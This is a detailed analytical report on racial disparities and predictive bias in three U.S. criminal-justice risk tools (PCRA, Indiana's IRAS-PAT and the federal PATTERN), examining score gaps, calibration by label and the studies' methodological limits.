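In the matched sample, Black people averaged 7.37 points and white people 6.23, a difference of 1.14 on the 18-point scale. Researchers usually divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, and call the result d. The standard deviation was about 3.3 points in each group, so d is 0.34. If both sets of scores followed bell curves that far apart, the curves would overlap by 86.5 percent, and a randomly chosen Black person would score higher than a randomly chosen white person about 60 percent of the time.

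The abstract's figure of 0.34 is for people matched on age, sex and offense type. In the unmatched group, the average scores were 7.65 and 5.79, with a d of 0.56 and 22 percent non-overlap. Chouldechova's figures for COMPAS in Broward, 0.60 and 24.5 percent, also come from unmatched people, so the PCRA gap was almost as wide as the COMPAS gap when measured the same way.

Skeem and Lowenkamp note that the 0.34 gap is much smaller than the gap on college admissions tests, where a meta-analysis put d at 0.99 for the SAT and 1.02 for the ACT. They call it similar to the gap in the criminal-history scores that judges already use under sentencing guidelines, where d was between 0.19 and 0.29 in four jurisdictions. But those guideline figures appear to come from unmatched groups, and the unmatched PCRA gap is about twice as large.

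The published results include arrest rates for each label by race, but not the share of each racial group that received each label. Those shares must have differed, because arrest rates within labels were close while the overall rates were 31 percent for Black people and 24 percent for white people. The low label covers scores up to 5 points. If scores followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a rough estimate is that 28 percent of the Black people and 41 percent of the white people in the matched sample had the low label. In the unmatched group, the estimates are 25 and 47 percent. Since 2012, federal policy has made people with the low label eligible for lighter supervision, so a larger share of white people would have qualified for it.

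To find where the gap came from, Skeem and Lowenkamp compared average points in each of the tool's five parts.

| Part of the PCRA | Maximum points | Black average | White average | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history, including age | 9 | 4.74 | 4.00 | 66% |
| Employment and education | 3 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 28% |
| Social networks | 3 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 6% |
| Attitudes | 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3% |
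| Substance abuse | 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −3% |
| Total | 18 | 7.37 | 6.23 | 100% |

Criminal history is the largest source of the gap partly because it supplies half of the possible points. Within it, the number of prior arrests accounted for 43 percent of the gap and past violent offenses for 20 percent. The PCRA also counts points for youth as criminal history. Age contributed nothing to the gap in the matched sample, but in the unmatched sample, where the Black group was younger, criminal history's share of the gap rose to 73 percent.

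### The principle from educational testing

Skeem and Lowenkamp took their approach to fairness from psychologists and educators, who have argued about group differences in test scores for decades. The main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education has published it with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association since 1966, according to the council's *Testing Standards*.

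Under the current edition, from 2014, differences between group averages "do not in and of themselves indicate lack of fairness". Skeem and Lowenkamp give the example of a weighing scale, which is not biased merely because women weigh less than men on average. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), written after a request that the University of California stop using admissions tests, compares criticism of the tests for reflecting unequal schooling to "blaming a thermometer for global warming".

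However, NCME quotes a passage from the Standards under which group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias". Test developers should also try to understand the differences and, if possible, reduce them. When two tests are equally valid and cost about the same, the Standards advise choosing the one with the smaller gap between groups. A probation agency that followed the Standards would therefore have to test its tool for predictive bias and also look for an equally accurate tool with a smaller racial gap. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept both duties, and say that a risk tool used at sentencing must be valid and seen as morally fair.

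The analogy with thermometers and scales has limits. A second scale can check the first, but researchers can check a risk score only against recorded arrests. Unlike a thermometer reading, a risk label can also affect what it describes. A higher label can bring more conditions of supervision, and a judge can send someone back to prison for breaking them. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that one observer could see the PCRA as giving Black people better access to costly services, while another could see the same supervision as extra social control. In their view, how unfair a score gap is depends less on its size than on the decision the score informs, how heavily it counts and what practice it replaces.

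### Whether criminal history is a proxy for race

The law professor Bernard Harcourt objects to relying on criminal history, the part of the PCRA that contributes most to the gap. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015), he argues that risk now amounts to little more than prior criminal history, which has become a proxy for race, so risk tools will worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. His 2010 version of the argument concerned plans to empty prisons by releasing low-risk people first, which would disproportionately benefit white prisoners, according to the summary in Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010). He proposed sending fewer people to prison in the first place. Based on the estimated shares for the PCRA's low label, a larger proportion of white prisoners would qualify for release if such a plan used that label and prisoners had scores like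 those of the people in this study.

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objects to different items. Starr, also a law professor, accepts the use of criminal history at sentencing because it bears on blame, but argues that using demographic and socioeconomic facts violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In a New York Times op-ed, *Sentencing, by the Numbers* (2014), Starr warned that markers of disadvantage would raise a defendant's score and most likely the sentence. Harcourt's objection covers the source of 66 percent of the PCRA gap, while Starr's mainly covers employment and education, the source of 28 percent.

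Skeem and Lowenkamp answered Harcourt by defining "proxy" precisely, using a framework that Kraemer and colleagues published in 2001. A proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with another factor that predicts that outcome. Carrying a lighter, for instance, predicts lung cancer only because smokers carry lighters. A mediator, by contrast, comes after another factor, is correlated with it, and accounts for some or all of the connection between that factor and the outcome.

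They applied the framework in three steps:

- **Order in time.** Race comes before criminal history.
- **Correlation.** The two are related, but weakly, with a correlation of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.
- **Dominance.** Criminal history would be a proxy for race only if race alone predicted violent arrest best. In fact the correlation with violent arrest was 0.21 for criminal history and 0.05 for race.

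They concluded that criminal history is a mediator. In a further analysis, 76 percent of the link between race and violent arrest ran through criminal history. They added that associations like these cannot establish causes.

The test answers the narrow question, but its result was almost certain beforehand because, as Skeem and Lowenkamp themselves note, criminal history usually predicts arrest far better than race does. Harcourt's conclusion also does not depend on the strict definition. A factor that differs by race and accounts for half of the points will raise Black people's scores, whether it is a proxy or a mediator. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that relying heavily on criminal history at sentencing would add more to racial disparities in prison than relying on other strong predictors would. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use "proxy" more broadly,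 writing of "proxy effects" from correlates of race such as criminal history. In that sense, a factor can predict arrest in its own right and still bring some of the effect of race into a score that leaves race out.

Treating criminal history as a mediator also doesn't explain why Black people had longer records. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the idea that their results merely show biased records predicting biased arrests. Their reasons are that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well in both groups, that the other items improved prediction after accounting for criminal history, and that similar tools also predict self-reported offending. The last reason is the strongest, although that evidence comes from other tools. The first is weaker because unequal policing could increase one group's past and future arrests together without changing how well one predicts the other.

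They reply to Starr that blame and risk are separate questions. In their view, the seriousness of the crime should set a range, say five to nine years, and risk should only help to choose a sentence within it. They also note that unemployment is often temporary. Among high-risk people under federal supervision, 79 percent were unemployed at the first assessment and 49 percent at the second. But someone with a high score could still get eight years instead of five partly for being out of work, which is what Starr objects to.

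Removing items has drawbacks under either proposal. If the PCRA had consisted of criminal history alone, d would still have been 0.34, so dropping employment and the rest would not have narrowed the gap relative to the spread of scores, though it would have reduced accuracy only slightly. For violent arrests, criminal history alone had an AUC of 0.71 among Black people and 0.75 among white people, almost the same as the full tool. Dropping criminal history would have narrowed the gap but increased predictive bias. At the same score for substance abuse, white people's odds of any arrest were 31 percent lower than Black people's, and for social networks and attitudes they were 26 percent lower. For criminal history the difference was only 9 percent. Items on which the groups score alike cannot account for a difference in their arrest rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggested a compromise, giving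 criminal history less weight and other items more, and tested reweighted PCRA scores in a 2020 study.

### Sentencing and other open questions

The federal courts do not use the PCRA to choose sentences. A note at the front of the study records Lowenkamp's advice against using the tool for sentencing or release decisions without research on those uses, because its developers did not design it for them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) likewise states that the agency has not fully examined the use of risk tools for purposes such as sentencing. The study is therefore poor evidence that risk scores are safe to use in court, although Skeem and Lowenkamp wrote it with the sentencing debate in mind. It covers people who had already been sentenced and were living in the community. Far fewer of them had convictions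 for violence than people in state systems, so the results may not carry over to state tools either.

Supervision could also have affected the arrest rates, because officers may have watched people with higher labels more closely or given them more help. Skeem and Lowenkamp think this could distort the comparison by race only if services worked better for one group, which they consider unlikely.

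The study also uses the labels assigned at intake, which can change. About nine months later, 47 percent of the people first labeled high risk had moved to a lower label. Officers can also override the label that the score produces. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* analyzes 259,571 people under federal supervision. A test of PCRA scores at intake therefore can't establish that the labels people actually had during supervision were equally accurate for both groups.

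Risk scores that closely match reoffending rates by race can still be inaccurate for other groups. A later study of the PCRA, summarized by Palo Alto University, found that the tool overestimated reoffending by older people and underestimated it for younger ones. Federal officers were still using the PCRA in late 2024, when the courts' journal, Federal Probation (2024), published research on adding regular reassessments to it. Officers now also rate people separately for the risk of violence. The 2016 study's figures by race are based on how officers scored the tool between 2010 and 2013.

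## Indiana's pretrial tool (IRAS-PAT)

A study of the Indiana Risk Assessment System – Pretrial Assessment Tool (IRAS-PAT), a bail tool, found that Black and white defendants received each risk label at almost the same rates, but outcome rates for a given label differed between the two groups. On the PCRA, by contrast, Black people had higher scores than white people, but a given score meant nearly the same for both groups.

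### Seven items and nine points

Staff complete the IRAS-PAT after an arrest, usually before the first court hearing. It has seven items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| First arrest before age 33 | 1 |
| Warrants for missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Three or more earlier stays in jail | 1 |
| Employment at the time of arrest | 1 for part-time work, 2 for no job |
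| Less than six months at the current address | 1 |
| Illegal drug use in the past six months | 1 |
| Severe drug problem | 1 |

The IRAS-PAT labels scores of 0 to 2 as low risk, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or more as high. In a case that reached the Indiana Supreme Court (2022), staff in Clay County had given four points to a woman charged with aiding a burglary. They reported her as a "moderate" risk of both re-arrest and missing court, because the tool has one score for both.

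Indiana took the tool from Ohio. *Jefferson County* (Lowder, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Ohio developers tested it on 452 defendants in seven counties. About 5 percent of defendants labeled low risk, 18 percent of those labeled moderate and 30 percent of those labeled high missed court or had a new arrest. But the developers scored people from detailed research interviews rather than the ordinary intake that counties use. Eleven Indiana counties began piloting the tool between January 2016 and March 2017, before anyone had formally validated it on Indiana defendants.

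### Similar shares with different outcome rates

Lowder, Lawson and Foudray prepared *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments* (2020) for the state's court office. The study combines records from five of the pilot counties (Allen, Hamilton, Hendricks, Jefferson and Monroe). It covers 3,539 defendants, 689 Black and 2,850 white, and about a year of assessments in each county, soon after the tool was introduced.

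Lowder and colleagues followed each person from release until the case ended. They recorded missed court dates, jail bookings for a new offense, and jail bookings of any kind. The last category, "any arrest," also includes bookings for reasons such as an old warrant or a probation violation.

The label shares below describe only released defendants, because the study leaves out people who stayed in jail until their cases ended. It also leaves out people whose cases were still open. In Jefferson County, the researchers started with 843 assessments and removed unmatched records, repeat assessments and these two groups. That left 398 people, only 17 of whom were Black.

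| Label | Share: Black | Share: white | Missed court: Black | Missed court: white | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 43% | 8% | 4% | 25% | 14% |
| Moderate | 50% | 44% | 13% | 13% | 42% | 36% |
| High | 10% | 12% | 17% | 26% | 52% | 61% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% | 36% | 30% |

Average scores were 3.18 for Black defendants and 3.09 for white defendants, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the PCRA and 0.60 for COMPAS in Broward County among unmatched people. Black defendants received the low label 92 percent as often as white defendants, so the tool would pass a four-fifths test on that label. Black defendants also received the high label slightly less often than white defendants.

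Black and white defendants also had nearly the same base rate for missed court dates. But among defendants with the low label, Black defendants missed court about twice as often as white defendants, and among those with the high label, about two thirds as often. The invented county with equal shares has the same pattern, and a similar one exists among women in federal prisons. The base rates for any arrest were 36 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. Because the two groups had such similar label shares, their arrest rates had to differ within at least one label. Arrest rates for a new offense differed mainly at the low label, at 14 percent for Black defendants and 8 percent for white defendants.

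The results by age were nearly the opposite of the results by race. Anyone under 33 automatically gets the point for an early first arrest, and only 38 percent of defendants under 33 received the low label, compared with 49 percent of older defendants. Yet the two age groups missed court at similar rates within each label: 5 and 4 percent at low, 13 percent each at moderate, and 23 and 27 percent at high. The label shares alone would have suggested bias by age but not by race.

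### The slope tests

Lowder and colleagues calculated AUCs and ran the same kind of regression that Skeem and Lowenkamp used for the PCRA, adding county and each person's time in the community. The last two rows of the table below give the interaction between race and the score or label as an odds ratio. A value of 1 would mean that risk rose equally steeply with the score or label in both groups.

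| Measure | Missed court | New offense | Any arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black defendants | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| AUC, white defendants | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Interaction of race with each extra point | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interaction of race with the high label (against low) | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The raw counts roughly reproduce the interaction between race and the high label for any arrest. Among white defendants, 218 of the 355 with the high label had an arrest, as did 171 of the 1,234 with the low label, so the odds of arrest were about 9.9 times as high with the high label as with the low label. Among Black defendants, the counts were 37 of 71 and 69 of 274, and the odds were about 3.2 times as high. The ratio for Black defendants was 0.33 times the ratio for white defendants, or 0.31 times after adjusting for county and time in the community.

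The interaction with the score was statistically significant for missed court dates (p = .009) and for any arrest (p < .001), but not for new offenses (p = .11).

A regression that includes race but no interaction between race and score would have missed most of this. In that model, Black defendants' odds of missing court were 1.23 times those of white defendants with the same score, which is not a significant difference. The errors at the two ends of the scale partly cancel out. Merging labels also hides the difference. If moderate and high are combined, as ProPublica combined medium and high in Broward, 43 percent of Black defendants and 42 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk label were arrested, so the tool looks fair when judged by positive predictive value.

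### What 71 people can establish

Lowder and colleagues emphasize that the tool over-classified Black defendants at the high label. Only 71 Black defendants had that label, and 12 of them missed court. If seven more had missed court, the rate would have matched the white rate. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, running from roughly 10 to 27 percent for Black defendants and 22 to 31 percent for white defendants. The nine-point gaps at the high label, for missed court and for any arrest, could each be due to chance when tested alone.

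The study gives stronger evidence that the low label understated Black defendants' chance of a recorded arrest than that the high label overstated it, because 274 Black defendants had the low label. The racial gap in any arrest at that label, 25 percent against 14 percent, is about four times its standard error.

The interaction tests are stronger than a comparison at one label because they use the whole range of scores, but they are also imprecise. For missed court dates, the interaction at the high label was 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.70, so the true difference in steepness could be anywhere from fairly modest to very large.

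### Why the rates were closer together for Black defendants

The less well a score predicts an outcome within a group, the closer the group's rate at each label is to its base rate. For missed court dates, Black defendants' rates ran from 8 percent at the low label to 17 percent at the high label, with a base rate of 11 percent. White defendants' rates ran from 4 to 26 percent, with almost the same base rate. Because the score predicted less well for Black defendants, they missed court more often than white defendants at the low label and less often at the high label. When the outcome was any arrest, Black defendants also had a higher base rate, which raised their rates at every label.

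To find out why the score was weaker, Lowder and colleagues tested the items one at a time. They first ran separate regressions for each race. Among white defendants, nearly every item helped to predict a missed court date. Among Black defendants, only unemployment did. (The study's conclusion names severe drug use instead, but its tables show unemployment.)

Comparing lists of significant items this way is unreliable because the white group was four times as large, and weaker effects are detectable in a larger group. Lowder and colleagues therefore drew a random sample of 689 white defendants, with the same number from each county as there were Black defendants. In this sample, only unemployment and three or more jail stays still predicted missed court dates for white defendants, which means much of the original contrast was due to sample size.

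They also weighted the white defendants so that they resembled the Black defendants in county, age, sex, total score, time in the community and type of charge. In the weighted data they tested directly whether each item's effect differed by race. Two items stood out:

- **Criminal history.** Having been in jail three or more times raised the odds of an arrest much less for Black defendants. The interaction was 0.43 for any arrest (p = .001) and 0.40 for a new offense (p = .003).
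- **Residential instability.** Having moved within six months also raised the odds of any arrest less for Black defendants, with an interaction of 0.57 (p = .024).

Lowder and colleagues suggest that for Black defendants these items may measure disadvantage more than risk. They cite research finding that Black people are more likely to be incarcerated and have less access to stable housing. If a Black defendant can be jailed three times for conduct that would have led to one jail stay for a white defendant, the incarceration item puts people with quite different behavior in the same category and predicts less well.

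The explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. The total score differed significantly by race in predicting missed court dates, but no single item did, so the tests do not show which items account for the difference. With nine interactions tested for each of three outcomes, about one of the 27 would reach p < .05 by chance, which makes the housing result especially less convincing.

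The main finding for any arrest held after weighting, with a score interaction of 0.80 (p = .003). The interaction became borderline significant for missed court dates (p = .050) and was close to 1 for new offenses.

Release decisions might also have contributed. If judges tended to detain the riskiest Black defendants with the high label and release the others, the released ones would have had lower rates than expected for that label. A study of released defendants can't rule this out, and matching on recorded characteristics doesn't fully solve the problem.

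### The twelve-county study

The updated study by Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2022), *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments*, covers all 11 pilot counties plus Vigo County, which started using the tool in 2020. Its sample has 6,919 defendants, 1,408 Black and 5,511 white.

| Label | Share: Black | Share: white | Missed court: Black | Missed court: white | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white |
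|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 36% | 8% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| Moderate | 54% | 45% | 17% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| High | 15% | 18% | 31% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 16% | 14% | 29% | 30% |

The average scores were again almost equal, at 3.52 and 3.48. Black defendants were more often labeled moderate risk and less often labeled low or high risk.

The finding for arrests held up but was weaker. The AUC for any arrest was 0.60 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. The interaction between race and the score was 0.89 (p = .004), closer to 1 than before, and it was no longer significant after weighting (p = .068). The interaction at the high label was significant both before weighting (0.48) and after (0.53). This time 209 Black defendants had the high label.

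The finding for missed court dates did not hold up. The AUCs were 0.66 and 0.69, which is not a significant difference, and Black defendants with the high label missed court more often than white defendants with the same label. The nine-point gap in the other direction in 2020 rested on 12 people who missed court. (One weighted test in 2022 did find a weaker rise in missed court dates for Black defendants at the high label, p = .037, but Lowder and colleagues concluded that there was no bias for this outcome.)

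The item-level explanation also changed. In the weighted data, criminal history and housing now predicted arrests about equally well in both groups. Only unemployment differed, raising the odds of any arrest less for Black defendants (interaction = 0.65, p = .036). Lowder and colleagues point to research suggesting that a criminal record does more damage to Black people's job prospects, so unemployment may indicate less about an individual. But two studies with partly overlapping data attributed the difference to different items, and neither explanation is secure. This part of the 2022 analysis also excluded 699 people because of missing item records.

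The second study isn't an independent replication, because its twelve counties include the original five. If the records from those five carried over unchanged, subtracting them gives a rough picture of the seven new counties, which had 719 Black defendants. In the new counties, 14 percent of Black and 13 percent of white defendants with the low label had an arrest, compared with 34 and 44 percent of those with the high label. The new counties would then show almost no gap at the low label, where the 2020 evidence was strongest, but would repeat the gap at the high label, where that evidence was weakest. These raw figures are a reason for caution more than a separate result, because they don't adjust for county and Black defendants may have been concentrated in places that recorded fewer arrests.

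Both studies support the limited conclusion that the tool predicts arrests for Black defendants better than chance but less well than for white defendants. The size of the gap is uncertain, and the gap is hard to trace to particular items. Neither sample represents Indiana as a whole. Of the five counties in the 2020 study, only Allen County is more than 10 percent Black.

### Release decisions

Predictive bias does not necessarily lead to harsher decisions for one group. To study decisions, *Differential prediction and disparate impact of pretrial risk assessments in practice* (Lowder, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,570 Black and white defendants who had IRAS-PAT assessments with two groups who did not, of 1,527 and 3,107 defendants. The data come from four counties between 2015 and 2018. Lowder, Ray and Grommon (2021) archived them as *Improving the Accuracy and Fairness of Pretrial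 Release Decisions*.

Black and white defendants differed in release rates, bail amounts and days in detention, but the researchers found no evidence that using the tool changed these outcomes differently for the two groups. They also confirmed that the tool predicted less well for Black defendants, and concluded that even a biased tool can improve release outcomes for both races compared with usual practice.

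The nearly equal label shares help explain how both findings can be true. If judges respond to a label the same way regardless of the defendant's race, and the labels are about equally common in each group, the tool will change the two groups' release rates by similar amounts. Weaker prediction harms individuals within the Black group. Some defendants who would have returned to court get the high label, and some who will be arrested get the low one. Comparing average release rates does not reveal these errors.

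The design also limits the finding, because the tool was not assigned at random and matching removes only recorded differences. The study detected no difference in effects by race, but this does not show that the effects were equal, particularly for the small number of Black defendants with the high label. A companion study, Lowder (2021), *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, compared decisions with and without the tool for defendants overall. The Indiana Lawyer's *Studies show initial success in state pretrial release assessments* reported that re-arrest was slightly more common where courts used the tool, so the gains in release had a drawback.

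Indiana still uses the IRAS-PAT. Indiana Courts' *Indiana Pretrial Services Rules* (2026), in force since April 2026, require that a current result be considered in decisions about release and supervision. The July 2022 study is the newest on the Indiana Office of Court Services' list of research on the tool. In November 2026, voters approved an amendment that allows judges to hold more defendants without bail (Kelly, 2026, *Voters change Indiana's Constitution — twice*).

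## The federal prison risk tool (PATTERN)

The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores people serving federal sentences with PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a set of four tools, two for men and two for women. The men's tools produce wide racial gaps in labels, as the PCRA did. One of the women's tools gives Black and white women similar labels, but the same label corresponds to different recidivism rates for the two groups, as in Indiana.

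The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), from the National Institute of Justice, the U.S. Department of Justice's research agency, has the most detailed figures by race. It covers 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The men's tool for general recidivism labeled 59.1 percent of Black men and 38.0 percent of white men medium or high risk. The gap was nearly the same on the men's tool for violent recidivism. But the general tool overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's, while the violent tool understated it.

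### Four tools, four labels and time credits

The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk tool for federal prisons. The National Institute of Justice hired three researchers to build it in 2019 and two others, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it every year. The Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in January 2021, corrected errors in the scoring, and the department then rebuilt the tool. The Bureau of Prisons has used the rebuilt version, 1.3, since 2022.

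The two general tools predict whether a person will be arrested again or return to federal custody within three years of release. The two violent tools predict an arrest for a violent offense, a category that includes weapons offenses. All four draw on a list of 15 items, but the points differ by tool. The table shows the cut points and some of the items that carry the most points.

| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
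|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 26 (over 60 is 0) | 35 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Longest criminal history | 40 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Serious violence in the past 5 years | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Current violent offense | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 or more programs completed | −12 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Low label starts at | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium label starts at | 40 | 25 | 39 | 12 |
| High label starts at | 55 | 32 | 53 | 18 |

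Scores below the start of the low label have the minimum label. (The attorney general moved the cut points of the two general tools in April 2022, and the review uses the new ones.)

For example, a 32-year-old man might have a drug conviction, 8 criminal history points, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence, escapes or trouble in prison. On the general tool he scores 21 for age, 24 for criminal history and −2 for the diploma, for a total of 43, which is medium risk. On the violent tool he scores 19, which is low. Completing two programs would take 6 points off his general score and change that label to low. Turning 41 would also change it to low. A woman with the same record scores 36 on the women's general tool, which is already low.

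The labels affect how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programs. Those with a minimum or low label earn 15 days if their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments, which adds about 60 days of credit per year. The credits let people move earlier to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Federal Prisons* (January 2026) that people with a medium or high label must also petition the warden before the bureau applies their credits. GAO found that, in practice, people earn credits by keeping an eligible status, whether or not they complete any programs.

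Someone needs a minimum or low label on both tools to earn time credits at the higher rate. In the review, 47.5 percent of men and 80.3 percent of women met this condition at their last assessment. The two tools put 88.5 percent of men on the same side of the line between low and medium.

Many prisoners cannot earn these credits because of the offense they are serving time for. In the review, 57 percent of the men and 88 percent of the women would have been eligible. The label shares by race cover everyone, including ineligible prisoners. Some violent offenses disqualify a person, and 43 percent of Black men had a current violent offense, compared with 28 percent of white men. The racial gap in labels among eligible men could therefore be quite different from the published one.

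### Labels calculated after the fact

Hester and Labrecque began with 42,717 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, excluding those another agency wanted to hold and those known to have died within three years. They then dropped 2,424 people whose first classification used older rules, most of whom were admitted before September 2006. That left 35,136 men and 5,157 women.

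PATTERN came into use in January 2020, after all of these people had been released. The reviewers calculated the scores each person would have received at their first and last classifications in prison. The labels therefore could not have affected anyone's release date or supervision, as they could have in the PCRA and COMPAS studies. But the review cannot show how well the tool works when staff and prisoners know that a label has consequences.

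Within three years, 46.8 percent of the men and 31.4 percent of the women had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. The rates of arrest for a violent offense were 18.9 and 5.5 percent.

### Label shares for five groups

These are the men's labels on the general tool at the last assessment before release:

| Men | Number | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | Medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
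| White | 10,869 | 19.8% | 42.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Black | 14,750 | 3.9% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 59.1% |
| Hispanic | 7,514 | 8.9% | 51.9% | 22.5% | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| Native American | 1,421 | 2.4% | 32.3% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 65.3% |
| Asian | 582 | 25.1% | 49.0% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 26.0% |

For the other three tools, the next table gives the two ends of the scale. The rest of each group had the low label.

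| Group | Men, violent: minimum | Men, violent: medium or high | Women, general: minimum | Women, general: medium or high | Women, violent: minimum | Women, violent: medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28.2% | 34.5% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 47.3% | 5.4% |
| Black | 6.8% | 55.8% | 31.1% | 21.0% | 47.4% | 11.0% |
| Hispanic | 14.9% | 37.8% | 26.5% | 15.0% | 49.1% | 5.6% |
| Native American | 3.5% | 73.4% | 10.1% | 24.6% | 19.4% | 21.3% |
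| Asian | 37.1% | 24.4% | 56.3% | 11.5% | 67.7% | 5.2% |

The review's table gives the correct shares of women labeled medium or high risk on the general tool, 21.0 percent for white women and 19.6 percent for Black women. The review's text instead gives 5.4 and 11.0 percent, which are the shares on the violent tool. Those figures wrongly suggest that Black women were about twice as likely as white women to have a higher label for general recidivism.

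The apparent gap between Black and white men depends on the label and the assessment date. In the next table, the gap is the Black share minus the white share on the general tool, and the ratio is the Black share divided by the white share.

| Label | Gap, first assessment | Ratio | Gap, last assessment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −7.9 points | 0.12 | −15.9 points | 0.20 |
| Low | −20.0 points | 0.56 | −5.2 points | 0.88 |
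| Medium or high | +27.8 points | 1.61 | +21.1 points | 1.56 |
| High | +19.6 points | 1.79 | +11.3 points | 1.60 |

In percentage points, the gap in medium or high labels shrank by a quarter between the two assessments, while the gap in minimum labels doubled. At release, white men were five times as likely as Black men to have the minimum label but only 1.1 times as likely to have the low one. The result under the four-fifths rule also depends on which labels are compared. Black men had a minimum or low label 66 percent as often as white men, which fails the test, but they had a label other than high 86 percent as often, which passes.

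The order of the groups also changed between the first and last assessments. At the first, Black men were the group most often rated medium or high risk (73.4 percent, against 72.2 percent of Native American men). By the last, Black men's average score had fallen by 7.2 points and Native American men's by 2.4. Sixty-four percent of Native American men had completed no programs, compared with about 43 percent of Black men. That probably explains some of the difference in how far scores fell, though the review does not test it.

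Much of the movement between labels has little to do with programs. Among men with at least two assessments, the average general score fell by 7.5 points, and aging accounted for 2.4 of those points. Recidivism still varied with these label changes. The rate was 35.5 percent for men who moved to a lower label, 47.4 percent for men whose label stayed the same, and 64.8 percent for men who moved to a higher one.

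### Where the men's score gap comes from

At the last assessment, Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general tool and white men 29.8. The difference is about 0.60 standard deviations, the same as for COMPAS in Broward County and close to the unmatched gap on the PCRA. The review also publishes how each group was spread over the categories of every item. Multiplying those shares by the points in the scoring guide divides the 13-point gap among the items:

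| Items | White average | Black average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history points | 16.5 | 23.1 | 6.6 |
| Age | 15.4 | 19.4 | 4.1 |
| Current violent offense and past violence | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Education, drug treatment, programs and conduct in prison | −6.7 | −5.9 | 0.8 |
| Escapes and sex offenses | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | 29.7 | 42.7 | 13.0 |

(The totals are 0.1 below the published averages because the published shares are rounded.) Criminal history accounts for half of the gap and age for nearly a third. Of the white men, 29 percent were over 50, compared with 12 percent of the Black men. The items a prisoner can improve account for very little of the gap, though they are the basis for the claim that the tool rewards effort. Black men completed slightly more programs on average than white men, which narrowed the gap by 0.2 points.

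Black and white women had similar average general scores, 20.5 and 20.3, but their records differed. Black women had fewer criminal history points than white women and were more likely to have no recorded drug problem, which lowered their scores. They were also younger and had more incident reports in prison and more past violence, which raised their scores by nearly the same amount.

### What the labels imply, and what happened

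The review's appendix counts how many people with each label had a new arrest or a return to custody, so the identity from the first section can be worked through for every group. For men on the general tool, the three-year rates were:

| Men | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | Everyone | Expected at white men's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.8% | 32.3% | 63.1% | 80.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
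| Black | 6.7% | 29.7% | 55.3% | 75.6% | 50.0% | 54.9% |
| Hispanic | 6.7% | 30.8% | 58.0% | 75.7% | 42.3% | 45.4% |
| Native American | 11.8% | 56.0% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Asian | 2.7% | 19.6% | 53.3% | 80.3% | 27.7% | 37.4% |

The last column combines each group's own label shares with white men's rates. It shows what the group's recidivism would have been if every label had meant the same as it did for white men. For Black men, the sum is:

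0.039 × 11.8 + 0.370 × 32.3 + 0.290 × 63.1 + 0.301 × 80.4 = 54.9 percent

The observed rate was 50.0 percent. Black men's labels therefore implied a recidivism rate 11.7 points above white men's, and the actual difference was 6.8 points. The other 4.9 points are the extent to which the labels overstated Black men's risk, taking white men's rates as the standard. (Starting from Black men's rates and applying them to white men's shares gives a similar split, 11.3 and 4.5.)

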